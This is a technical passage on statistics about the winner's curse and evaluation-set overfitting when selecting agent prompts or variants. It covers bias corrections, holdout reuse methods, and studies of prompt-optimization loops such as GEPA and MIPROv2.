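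The stricter test makes an accepted variant more likely to be a real improvement. The 2-point variant is about five times as likely as a useless one to pass the uncorrected test, and about 12 times as likely to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Among variants that pass the Bonferroni threshold, the size of the measured gain barely helps distinguish a useful variant from a useless one, because the average measured gain is 7.0 points for the 2-point variant and 6.8 for a useless one.

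A variant that passes a Bonferroni-corrected test may still be no better than the incumbent. Suppose one variant in ten is 2 points better and the other nine are no better. With 1,000 conversations per variant, 66% of the variants that pass the uncorrected test are false positives, as are 44% of those that pass the Bonferroni threshold. The correction limits how often the team accepts a useless variant, but good variants rarely pass either. With 16,000 conversations per variant, the share of false positives among those that pass the Bonferroni threshold falls to about 3%.

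The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named two ways a significant result can mislead about a real effect. One is the Type M (magnitude) error, in which the estimate exaggerates the effect. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. In the example with 1,000 conversations, it is 2.4 for the uncorrected test and 3.5 for Bonferroni. Spotify's *Lesson 11: The winner's curse* gives a ratio of 4.19 for a test with 8.3% power. Even at 80% power, the usual standard, a significant result overstates the effect by about 13% on average.

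A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. It is rare except at very low power. In Spotify's example with 8.3% power, about 6% of the significant results have the wrong sign. The share approaches 50% as power falls to 5%, because a two-sided test is then detecting only noise. For a team that launches improvements, the error to worry about is a harmful variant that passes. With 1,000 conversations, a variant that is truly 1 point worse than the incumbent passes the uncorrected test 1.8% of the time, and when it passes, it shows an average gain of 4.4 points. The risk is small for one variant but adds up if most proposed changes are harmful, as they were in Hu and Tang's experiments.

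Both errors depend on the true effect, which the team does not know. Before a test, the team can calculate how exaggerated a significant result would be if the true gain were, say, 1 point, but it cannot tell from the result alone how exaggerated its estimate is.

### Evidence from product experiments

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the exaggeration directly at Microsoft in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*. They took 1,026 experiments by one product team and randomly split the traffic of each into two halves, creating two independent runs. In the first half, 168 experiments had a p-value below 0.1 for a measure of user engagement. About 103 would have done so by chance if none of the changes had any effect. Among those 168 experiments, gains and losses were both smaller on average in the second half, which had not been used to select them.

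The paper plots the shrinkage as a curve and gives no single average. Weak effects shrank almost to nothing, very large ones hardly shrank, and shrinkage was greater in experiments with fewer than 20 million users. In a related analysis of more than 1,000 experiments, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the comparison value for only about 81% of results with p-values below 0.05 on both metrics examined, compared with 93% to 94% of all results. Few agent teams have samples near this size, but exaggeration depends on how large the true effects are relative to the noise, and true effects are small in a mature product that has already been improved many times.

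If a result is a false positive, none of the measured gain is real. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, estimated how common this is from 4,964 effects in 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. Using three statistical methods, they estimated that 18% to 25% of significant results were false positives in tests at the 5% level, and 28% to 37% in tests at the 10% level, mainly because about 70% of the changes had no effect. They conclude that a company should expect about one in five significant changes to do nothing after launch. These estimates are model-based, since nobody re-ran the experiments.

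The problem is worse when tests are too small. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate the probability that a significant improvement is false:

false positive risk = α × π / (α × π + power × (1 − π))

π is the share of tested changes that bring no improvement. α is 0.025, because only half of the false positives in a two-sided 5% test look like improvements. At Microsoft, where about a third of tested ideas succeeded, the risk that a statistically significant improvement is a false positive is 6% with 80% power and 20% with 20% power. At Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, where about 10% succeeded, the risk is 22% and 53% at those power levels.

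Their main example is a published test of two landing pages. The old page had 82 visitors and 3 conversions, and the new one had 75 visitors and 12 conversions. The website that published the test reported a 337% improvement with a p-value of 0.009. To detect a 10% improvement with 80% power, the test would have needed 41,642 visitors per page. Its actual power was about 3%, which gives a false positive risk of 63% even with Microsoft's success rate. About 80 visitors per page are enough to detect a 337% improvement, but the three authors never saw an improvement in conversions anywhere near that size in the tens of thousands of tests they were involved in at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft.

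Kohavi and his co-authors cite an estimate that neuroscience studies typically have 8% to 31% power and inflate the effects they first report by 25% to 50%. They also give a rule of thumb for the sample size needed for 80% power: 16 × variance / (smallest effect of interest)². If a support agent resolves 60% of conversations and the smallest gain of interest is 2 percentage points, each variant needs 16 × 0.24 / 0.02² = 9,600 conversations.

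Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, retested four website changes, such as rounded buttons, that earlier published tests had credited with large gains. They ran eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Some of the changes may work better under other conditions, but the researchers think it more likely that many of the original tests had less than 50% power. Even with millions of users, they could not measure effects on revenue precisely enough and had to use measures such as click-through rate.

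### Whether cheap, reversible changes need a significant result

A team choosing among prompts could argue that false positives hardly matter to it, as Feit and Berman (2018) argue for marketing in *Test & Roll*. If two versions perform equally well and switching is free, the company earns the same whichever it deploys, so a false positive costs it nothing. Significance testing also provides no rule for what to deploy when the result is not significant. With equal samples and no prior preference, the company should deploy the top scorer, as explained earlier.

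A strict test can miss large gains. Suppose a proposed variant is equally likely to be 2 points better or 2 points worse than the incumbent, and each handles 1,000 conversations. A team that launches the variant whenever it scores higher will launch 82% of the good variants and 18% of the bad ones, for an average gain of 0.64 points per test. With the uncorrected 5% test, the average gain is 0.23 points, and with the Bonferroni threshold it is 0.03.

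*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from Netflix data. If testing and launching cost nothing, the best p-value threshold for one of Netflix's programs is closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In the paper's simulations, a company that insists on 0.05 can lose nearly 80% of the achievable gains. The 0.05 threshold would be right if launching a change cost about nine times the size of the average effect, a cost the paper puts at roughly a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. It would also be right if the company weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains.

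The conclusion depends on how many proposed changes do harm. If only one variant in ten is 2 points better and the rest are 2 points worse, launching whatever scores higher loses 0.16 points per test on average, while launching only variants that pass the 5% test gains 0.04. For normally distributed effects, Sudijono and colleagues derive the same launch condition as Hu and Tang, which can be expressed as a p-value threshold. If the variants are as good as the incumbent on average, the best threshold is 0.5. In the earlier example where they are 1 point worse on average, the required gain of 2.4 points corresponds to a p-value of 0.06, so the conventional threshold of 0.05 is almost exactly right even though launching costs nothing.

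Adopting a useless variant can also do harm that is easy to overlook. Sudijono and colleagues mention the complexity that builds up as a company keeps adding changes to a product. Every useless routine in an agent's prompt has to be maintained and tested alongside later changes. A false positive can also end the search for something better. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues assume that it does, and put the expected loss from each false discovery at 1.95% in forgone improvement. A more expensive model differs from a reworded prompt because the team pays for it in every conversation.

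Being able to reverse a launch protects a team only if the team notices that the launch was a mistake. A 2-point fall in the resolution rate is smaller than the shifts T-Tech saw between periods, so a team that watches only the daily figures could easily miss it. To detect such a fall reliably, the team has to keep some traffic on the old configuration, and by the rule of thumb above it needs about 9,600 conversations on each configuration.

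## Estimating what the winner is worth

A team that has picked a winner still needs to know how that variant will perform after launch. In the running example, 20 variants are each tested on 1,000 conversations. They average 60%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner measures 63.4%, but its true score is only 61.0% on average. Several methods can correct the measured figure without knowledge of the true scores, but each relies on an assumption and has a drawback.

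### Fresh data, sample splitting and cross-fitting

The simplest correction is to test the winner on new conversations and ignore its old score. The new score played no part in the choice, so its error averages zero. This assumes that the new conversations resemble those the agent will handle after launch. Since traffic shifts from week to week, the team should run the incumbent over the same period and compare the two. The retest takes time and traffic, and with 1,000 new conversations the standard error is 1.55 points. Averaging the new score with the old one would bring back half of the inflation, about 1.2 points. The team also has to accept the new score whatever it is, because repeating the test until the result looks good is another round of selection.

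Sample splitting needs no new data. The team randomly divides each variant's conversations into halves A and B, picks the winner on A and estimates its score on B. The estimate is unbiased for that variant, but the choice and the estimate each use only half the data. With 500 conversations per variant, the winner's expected real lead falls from 1.0 to 0.8 points, and the standard error of the estimate rises from 1.55 to 2.2 points. The team could instead launch the variant that wins on the full data, but that may not be the variant whose score it estimated.

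Cross-fitting uses each half of the data both to pick a winner and to score one. The team picks a winner on A and scores it on B, then does the reverse and averages the two scores. The halves may pick different variants, so the result describes the procedure of picking a winner from half the data rather than one particular variant. If both halves pick the same variant, the average is that variant's raw score, with no correction for the winner's curse. The estimates are too low when the halves disagree and too high when they agree, so the method is right only on average over many experiments.

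Splitting the data into more parts brings the procedure closer to what the team does. With ten parts, the team picks a winner on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. In the running example, the variants picked this way are on average 0.04 points worse than the winner on the full data, compared with 0.24 points with two halves.

### Bootstrap bias correction

The team can estimate the inflation with a bootstrap, which repeats the selection on simulated data. The team treats the measured scores as if they were the true ones and simulates a new test by drawing 1,000 conversations, with replacement, from each variant's own record. It then picks the winner of the simulated test and notes how far that variant's simulated score exceeds its score in the real data. The average excess over a few hundred repetitions estimates the inflation, and the team subtracts it from the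 real winner's score. With this method, the team can still use all the data to choose the winner and doesn't have to assume anything about how the true scores are distributed.

The weakness is that noise spreads the measured scores more widely than the true ones, so picking the best variant is easier in the simulation than in reality. In the running example, the measured scores have a variance of 3.4 and the simulation adds noise with a variance of 2.4. The average estimate of the inflation is

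1.87 × 2.4 / √(3.4 + 2.4) ≈ 1.9 points

The actual inflation is 2.4 points, so the team would report about 61.6% instead of 61.0%. If all 20 variants are identical, the bootstrap removes only 2.0 of the 2.9 points of inflation.

When variants are identical, the bootstrap removes 71% of the inflation at any sample size, so more data does not help. Berman and colleagues trace this to a kink in the maximum function where two averages are equal. Known remedies are to draw smaller simulated samples or to treat variants with similar scores as tied. Both require the team to choose a setting, such as the simulated sample size, with little guidance from theory. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, very small samples overcorrected, pushing the estimate below the true score.

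### Shrinking the winner's score toward the average

Shrinkage pulls each score toward the average in proportion to its unreliability, using the formula from the discussion of whether the top scorer is the best bet. Statisticians call it empirical Bayes when the spread of the true scores is estimated from the data. For the support agent, subtracting the noise variance of 2.4 from the measured variance of 3.4 gives a true-score variance of 1.0. The reliability is again 1.0 / 3.4 = 29%, and the winner's expected true score is 60.0 + 0.29 × (63.4 − 60.0) = 61.0%.

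The true score varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of √(1.0 × 2.4/3.4), or 0.84 points, so the 95% range is 59.4% to 62.7%. The usual confidence interval around the raw score runs from 60.4% to 66.5%.

The method assumes that the variants come from a single population with normally distributed true scores. Twenty scores also give only a rough estimate of that population's spread, and the variance of 3.4 has a standard error of about 1.1. If the team had measured 4.5 instead, it would calculate a reliability of 0.47 and estimate the same winner's score at 61.6%. In about 18% of such tests, the scores vary less than expected from noise alone. The calculation then gives a reliability of zero and estimates every variant's score as the average. A team with records of similar tests can use them to get a steadier estimate.

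### Why a correct posterior needs no further adjustment

The shrinkage formula treats the winner exactly like the other 19 variants. It makes no extra deduction for the fact that the team picked this variant because it scored highest. According to a Bayesian argument that the statistician Philip Dawid made in 1994, none is needed. The argument has four premises:

1. The team knows the distribution of true scores in the population that the variants come from, called the prior.
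2. It knows how measured scores vary around true ones.
3. It picks the winner by the measured scores alone.
4. It uses all the measured scores to calculate the posterior, which is the distribution of each variant's true score given the data.

The 20 scores already determine which variant won, so learning that variant 7 won can't change the posterior. If the prior and the noise model are correct, the posterior mean is right on average for every possible set of scores, including those in which variant 7 comes first. Kessler proves the same in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* for features that a company launches only if their measured effect exceeds a threshold.

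"On average" here means across many variants from the same population. The shrunken score for a particular variant can still be biased. If the team repeatedly tested a variant with a true score of 62%, its shrunken scores would average 60.6%, which is too low. The shrunken scores of below-average variants would be too high on average.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from online experiments. If a company tests many different changes and estimates the effects of those it launches, it doesn't need to adjust for selection. If it tests one change several times and uses only the tests that passed, it does need to adjust, because the failed tests are also evidence about the change. An agent team would need to adjust if it tested a prompt five times and based its estimate on only the two good results.

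The prior is never exactly right in practice. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the team assumes 2 points, it will estimate the typical winner's true score at 62.2%, about 1.1 points too high. If it assumes half a point, its estimate will be 60.3%, about 0.7 points too low. Both errors are smaller than the raw score's error of 2.4 points.

Kessler, who works at Amazon, tested how shrinkage performs with wrong priors, using simulations with the noise levels of real Amazon experiments. In some simulations the true effects had heavy tails, meaning that very large effects were more common than under a normal distribution. Shrinkage estimated the total effect of the launched features with less bias than the raw results did in all cases but one. In that case, the standard deviation of the true effects was more than twice what the company assumed, so shrinkage removed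 too much of the real gains.

Heavy tails are plausible for agents. Most prompt edits change little, but an added tool may raise the resolution rate by 10 points. With a reliability of 0.29, ordinary shrinkage would credit a variant that measures 10 points above the average with a lead of only 2.9. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, therefore give each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the measured result. Applied to a variant's lead over the average, their formula is

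prior variance = (measured lead² + s²) / 4

A measured lead of 10 points then shrinks only to 9.1. But the formula also removes less of the luck from a typical lucky winner's lead. It shrinks a measured lead of 3.4 points to 1.9, whereas the right answer for normally distributed true scores is 1.0.

An error in the noise model can distort the estimate more. Suppose again that every user has two conversations with the same outcome, but the team treats all 1,000 as independent. The real noise variance is 4.8, so the measured scores have a variance of 5.8. The team subtracts only 2.4 and mistakes the remaining 3.4 for real differences. It calculates a reliability of 59% instead of 17%, and estimates the winner's lead at 2.6 points instead of 0.8. Kessler's simulations treat the noise variance as known, so they don't test for this error.

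### Conditional and hybrid confidence intervals

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) presents a method for teams that don't want to assume anything about the population of variants. Berman and colleagues describe and test this method. It assumes normal noise with a known standard error and calculates the winner's expected score, given that it had to beat the runner-up.

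Suppose the winner measured 63.4% and the runner-up 62.6%. If the winning variant had scored below 62.6%, the runner-up would have won instead, so the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below 62.6%. For each possible true score, the team can use this truncated distribution to calculate the probability of measuring 63.4% or more. The point estimate is the true score for which this probability is 50%, here 61.8%. The 95% confidence interval contains all true scores for which this probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%, here about 52% to 66%.

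The interval is more than twice as wide as the usual one because the winner is only 0.8 points ahead of the runner-up. Even a much worse variant, if it won at all, would typically win by a small margin like this, so the data can't rule out a low true score. When the top two variants are almost tied, the interval can become extremely wide.

The hybrid method limits this problem. The team first calculates an interval around each variant's score, wide enough that all 20 intervals contain the true scores with 99.5% probability. The winner's interval extends 5.7 points in each direction. The team then repeats the conditional calculation but considers only true scores within the winner's interval, with slightly stricter limits to keep the total error rate at 5%. In the example, the hybrid interval runs from about 58% to 66%. It is still much wider than the range from shrinkage, which is more precise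 because it assumes that the variants come from one population.

In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid intervals were often wider than necessary, but with yes-or-no outcomes and small samples they contained the true score less than 95% of the time. The researchers propose an alternative based on empirical likelihood that does not require normally distributed data and adjusts its threshold when the top variants appear to be tied. Its coverage stayed close to 95% with yes-or-no outcomes, so it is the safer choice for resolution rates.

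### Which correction suits which purpose

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two variants and 20 to 100 participants in total. No method was best for every purpose. Their recommendations depend on Cohen's d, the difference between the two true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

By that measure, differences between agent variants are tiny. A 2-point difference in a resolution rate of about 60% is a d of only 0.04. But selection depends on the size of the difference relative to its standard error, which is smaller for agent teams because they have much larger samples. For each d, the second column of the table gives the difference that is as easy to detect with 1,000 conversations per variant as that d is with 100 participants.

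| Cohen's d | Equivalent difference, in points | Least bias in the winner's score | Best confidence interval | Best choice of variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cross-fitting | sample splitting | does not matter |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | cross-fitting | hybrid or empirical likelihood | highest raw score |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | cross-fitting | hybrid or empirical likelihood | highest raw score |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | no correction | usual interval | highest raw score |

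Most agent teams work in the range of the first two rows, where corrections matter most. They don't know which row applies, because that depends on the true difference, which they are trying to estimate.

The least biased method may not be the most accurate in a single experiment. Cross-fitting is right on average, but its estimates vary more than those of a slightly biased method, so its mean squared error, which counts both bias and variability, can be larger. For tied variants, the paper's text recommends the bootstrap by this criterion, while its summary table recommends shrinkage. Extra variability also makes it harder to tell whether a winner beats the incumbent, so a team that corrects the bias may reject a good variant.

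Another simulation by Berman and colleagues is closer to an agent team's situation. It was based on data from the testing platform Optimizely and assumed a success rate of 63%, no true effect for 82% of variants, and 5,700 users divided among two to ten variants. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few variants, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few variants, and the bootstrap had the lowest with many. As in the two-variant simulations, picking the variant with the highest raw score gave the lowest regret. A team can therefore choose the winner using all the data and estimate its value with a separate method.

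### Adding up the gains of many experiments

Companies often add up the measured gains of everything they launched in a year, for example to decide which product groups get more staff. The errors do not cancel out, because selection biases the launched results upward. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* that running more experiments of the same size makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

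Lee and Shen, at Airbnb, published a correction for such totals in 2018. It follows from the earlier formula for the average gain of accepted variants. A variant with true gain δ, standard error d and required gain t overstates its gain by d × φ(u)/(1 − Φ(u)) if it passes, where u = (t − δ)/d. It passes with probability 1 − Φ(u). Multiplying the two gives its expected contribution to the overstatement, and the total for all tested variants, whether launched or not, is

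expected overstatement = sum of d × φ((t − δ)/d)

Suppose a team runs ten tests at the uncorrected 5% level with 1,000 conversations per variant. One variant is truly 2 points better than the incumbent and the other nine are no better. On average, the good variant adds 0.67 points to the overstatement and each of the others adds 0.23, for a total of 2.7. The team would, on average, report total gains of 3.2 points but get 0.5.

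The true gains in the formula are unknown, so Lee and Shen substitute the measured ones. Because these are noisy, the correction can be inaccurate when most effects are close to zero. In this example, it would subtract 3.4 points on average instead of 2.7 and turn a small real gain into an apparent loss. As Mudd and colleagues note, the method also corrects only the total. A team that wants to know what a particular variant is worth needs one of the other methods.

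At Amazon, Kessler applied shrinkage to the features that met the launch criteria in tests run in 2023. This made the estimated total effect on an engagement metric nearly 60% smaller than the sum of the raw results. The correction also raised one product group's share of the total from 7% to 10% and lowered another's from 3% to 1.5%. Without it, the company would have been rewarding some groups for running noisier tests. Nobody knows the true total, so these results don't show whether the corrected estimate is accurate.

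Chou and colleagues used cross-validation on 123 past A/B tests at Netflix to choose a rule for deciding which version to launch. They divided the users in each test into several parts, applied a candidate rule to all but one part, and measured the effect of the version it picked on the users left out. They did this for each part in turn and added up the effects across the tests. Cross-validation slightly underestimates what a rule would achieve, because the rule is applied to less data than it would be in practice. The estimates barely changed when the researchers used more parts, which suggests this bias was small.

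Netflix launches features according to a short-term proxy for a long-term business metric. Chou and colleagues compared the existing proxy with a new one, and with a rule that accepted a significant gain in either. In the raw data, the either-or rule seemed far better than the new proxy alone, but after cross-validation the two were about equal. Chance can create a false advantage like this because if one version happens to get users who are more engaged, both the proxy and the long-term metric rise even if the version has no effect. The researchers estimated that the either-or rule would have increased the cumulative gain by about 33% over the existing rule, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted it.

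All these totals assume that gains from separate experiments add up, which is a reasonable approximation for small changes in different parts of a large product. The assumption is less safe for an agent because its prompt, model and tools interact. For example, two prompt changes that each gain 2 points may fix the same failures and together gain little more than 2.

### SIREN and the question of what to estimate

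Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for automatic prompt searches. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended and produced a shortlist of candidates. It needs a pool of test questions that the search did not use. The procedure is:

1. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
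3. Score every candidate on the other half and calculate the weighted average.
4. Repeat with ten different divisions and average the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval with a form of bootstrap that accounts for each question's effect on both the weights and the final scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro. For each subject, they used eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. As a yardstick, they calculated the score that SIREN's weighting rule would achieve over 100,000 random divisions of the data. On average, the best candidate's raw score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above this yardstick, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. By the same yardstick, SIREN correctly indicated in 167 of the 176 cases whether the tuned system was better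 than the default prompt, while the raw score did so in 109.

Much of this gap comes from the yardstick. SIREN weights each candidate by e raised to the power of its score, with scores between 0 and 1. A candidate that scores 65% therefore gets only 5% more weight than one that scores 60%, so the weighted average is almost the plain average of the shortlist. But a team normally deploys its best candidate, not a random one from the shortlist. For the 20 support agents, this yardstick would be 60.0%. The winner's raw score of 63.4% would appear 3.4 points too high, although only 2.4 points are inflation. The other point is the winner's real advantage over the average variant.

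The choice of measure also affects the comparison with the default prompt. In an extension to philosophy and economics questions, the tuned system was worse than the default in 40 of 44 cases by this measure. The average candidate on a shortlist can easily be worse than the default even if the best one is better.

An appendix to the paper compares each method with its own target. The raw score's target is the expected score of the single winning candidate, and SIREN's is the expected score of its weighted mixture. The average absolute error is then 0.22 points for the raw score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both are right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. Picking a winner on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other does worse because it uses less data. Its average error is 1.28 points, and it is right in 126 cases.

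However, this comparison cannot show that the raw score is free of inflation. The researchers simulated new tests by redrawing questions from the same table of results and treated each candidate's average in that table as its true score, so any luck a candidate had on the original questions counted as real ability. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the error from that luck, which matters most to a team about to deploy the winner.

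A simulation in the same paper isolates the inflation by making all candidates equally good, so the best candidate and the weighted mixture have the same true score. Each candidate answered 500 questions. With one candidate, the raw score was accurate. With 50, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 49% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained it about 94% of the time.

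SIREN is therefore a sound way to estimate the value of a weighted mixture, but a team that deploys a single variant needs an estimate for that variant. Giving almost all the weight to the top scorer would bring the mixture's value closer to that variant's, but SIREN's mathematical guarantees require weights that change smoothly with the scores. When Zhang and colleagues gave all the weight to the top scorer in simulations with nearly tied candidates, coverage fell to 89.8%. The guarantees also require that the shortlist be fixed before anyone uses the evaluation pool, so they don't apply to a search that keeps generating new candidates based on its results on the same questions.

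## Reusing the same evaluation set over many rounds

SIREN requires a fixed shortlist, which many teams don't have. They try new variants every week on the same set of test conversations, and write next week's variants after seeing this week's scores. Automatic searches over prompts and harnesses do the same thing faster.

### Why reuse differs from a single choice

Suppose a team tries 99 rewrites of a prompt, one after another, on the same 1,000 test conversations, and replaces the current prompt whenever a rewrite scores higher. If all 100 prompts are equally good, the i-th one tested has a 1 in i chance of beating all the earlier ones, so the team will accept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 rewrites on average. With a standard error of 1.55 points, the final prompt will score about 2.51 × 1.55 = 3.9 points more than the original. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng,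 2026) proposes this calculation as a benchmark for loops that improve nothing. The team sees about four successive improvements, but the inflation is the same as if it had tested all 100 prompts at once and kept the best. The calculation assumes independent errors. Testing every prompt on the same conversations correlates the errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

Reuse does more damage when the scores influence what the team tries next, a problem statisticians call adaptive overfitting. Suppose a team scores 200 sheets of random answers on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best sheet will score about 54%. The team then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote across all 200 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 64% on this test and 50% on new questions, because each score gave a little information about this test's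 correct answers and the vote combined that information. A language model that reads the failed test tasks and writes a rule for each one can overfit in a similar way.

Multiple-comparison corrections don't cover this kind of reuse. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that they account for the number of variants and rounds but assume that nobody used the evaluation set to create the variants.

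### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to restrict what the team learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Applied to agents, it works like this:

1. The team divides its tasks into a development set, which anyone may study, and a holdout set, which only a control program can read.
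2. The program scores each new variant on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say about 3 points, it reports only the development score.
4. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as a variant does about equally well on the development set and the holdout, the team learns almost nothing about the holdout tasks. The team uses up the budget only when a variant has overfitted the development set, and the noise hides the influence of any single task. This protection is limited because, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted variants the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

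Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where participants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard:

1. The program stores the best score so far and a margin, say 1 point.
2. If a new entry beats the best score by more than the margin, the program reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and stores it as the best.
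3. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

With a margin of 1 point, the reported score can rise at most about 100 times. This limits how many sequences of feedback a participant can receive, and therefore how many different entries the feedback can lead to. Each sequence determines the entries without further knowledge of the test set, so ordinary error bounds apply to them. With k entries and n test items, the error of the best reported score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3) if the margin is well chosen. If the leaderboard reveals every score, the error can grow with √k.

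The Ladder's protection weakens if one person holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team whose engineers share their findings should therefore run one Ladder for all of them.

When Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder under a deliberate attack, it showed only a small bias, while a conventional leaderboard quickly became inaccurate. On entries from a real Kaggle competition, the two produced nearly the same ranking because participants had hardly overfitted. Chen and colleagues note that studies of Kaggle and the image benchmark ImageNet also found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Those test sets are usually much larger than the few dozen tasks that many agent searches use.

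### Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang measured how much scores become inflated when language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model was given its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same in every round, and the best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang then compared the final instruction's selection score with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

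They fixed the design and five hypotheses in a dated plan before starting the 336 runs. Most runs were in groups of eight that differed only in their random seed. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 runs had finished, and disclose this and several smaller deviations. The table shows averages in percentage points. "True gain" is the improvement over the starting instruction on the held-out items.

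| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run while accuracy on new items fell slightly. The larger set led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no rule or set size gained more than about 3 points.

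The inflation grew over the rounds. With 16 items, the incumbent's inflation exceeded the starting instruction's by an average of 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, the difference reached only 1.7 points.

Hu and Tang also ran loops in which Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction, as most production teams do. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the true changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Each average covers eight runs, four of which the researchers added after seeing the first results, so this evidence is weaker than that from the pre-registered study.

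Two widely used prompt optimizers had the same problem. GEPA rewrites an instruction after examining failures on training tasks, scores all its candidates on the same validation items, and returns the top scorer. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points when the true gain was 19.2, and the reported gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points when the true gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the program was 0.9 points worse. With 256 items, reported and true gains differed by at most 3 points. In longer runs with 16 items, the reported gain on TREC exceeded the true gain by up to 26.5 points.

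A larger validation set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not improve its results. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 candidates with 16 validation items and 9 with 256, because scoring each candidate on the larger set took more evaluations. Its true gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256. The other optimizer, MIPROv2, writes a fixed pool of instructions before searching among them, so a larger validation set does not shrink the pool. Its true gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 reported a 5-point gain for programs that were actually 1.6 points worse.

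### How much of this inflation comes from adaptation

Most of this inflation may come from ordinary selection. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, the model's examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the selection set could influence new versions only by determining which earlier versions the loop accepted. In their earlier exploratory runs, the examples came from the selection set itself. With 16 items, late inflation was 16.5 points in the exploratory runs and 13.6 in the pre-registered runs. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the two studies also differed in other ways.

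*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compared an evolutionary prompt search with a simulation that picked the best prompt from a fixed pool. With the same number of candidates and test items, the simulation reproduced the search's bias on all three tasks. The effect is larger in GEPA, where large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times what Hu and Tang's formula for a single choice predicts. GEPA's pool contains only candidates that had already done well enough to be kept, which may explain part of the excess.

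### Lucky incumbents and lock-in

Reuse can also make a loop reject real improvements. Suppose the incumbent has a true score of 61% but scores 63.4% on the fixed test set by luck. A new variant with a true score of 62% will score about 62% on average, so the team will usually reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is weaker when the variants are similar, because a small rewrite that gives mostly the same answers also gets most of the incumbent's lucky gain.

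Their data are consistent with lock-in but do not prove it. With 16 items, the measured gain of an instruction that replaced an earlier winner was too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh data predicts 9.7. We would expect this smaller error if new versions have to beat a score already inflated by luck. In the later rounds, 14% of new versions had measured held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points, and the loops accepted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many of these versions may not have been better.

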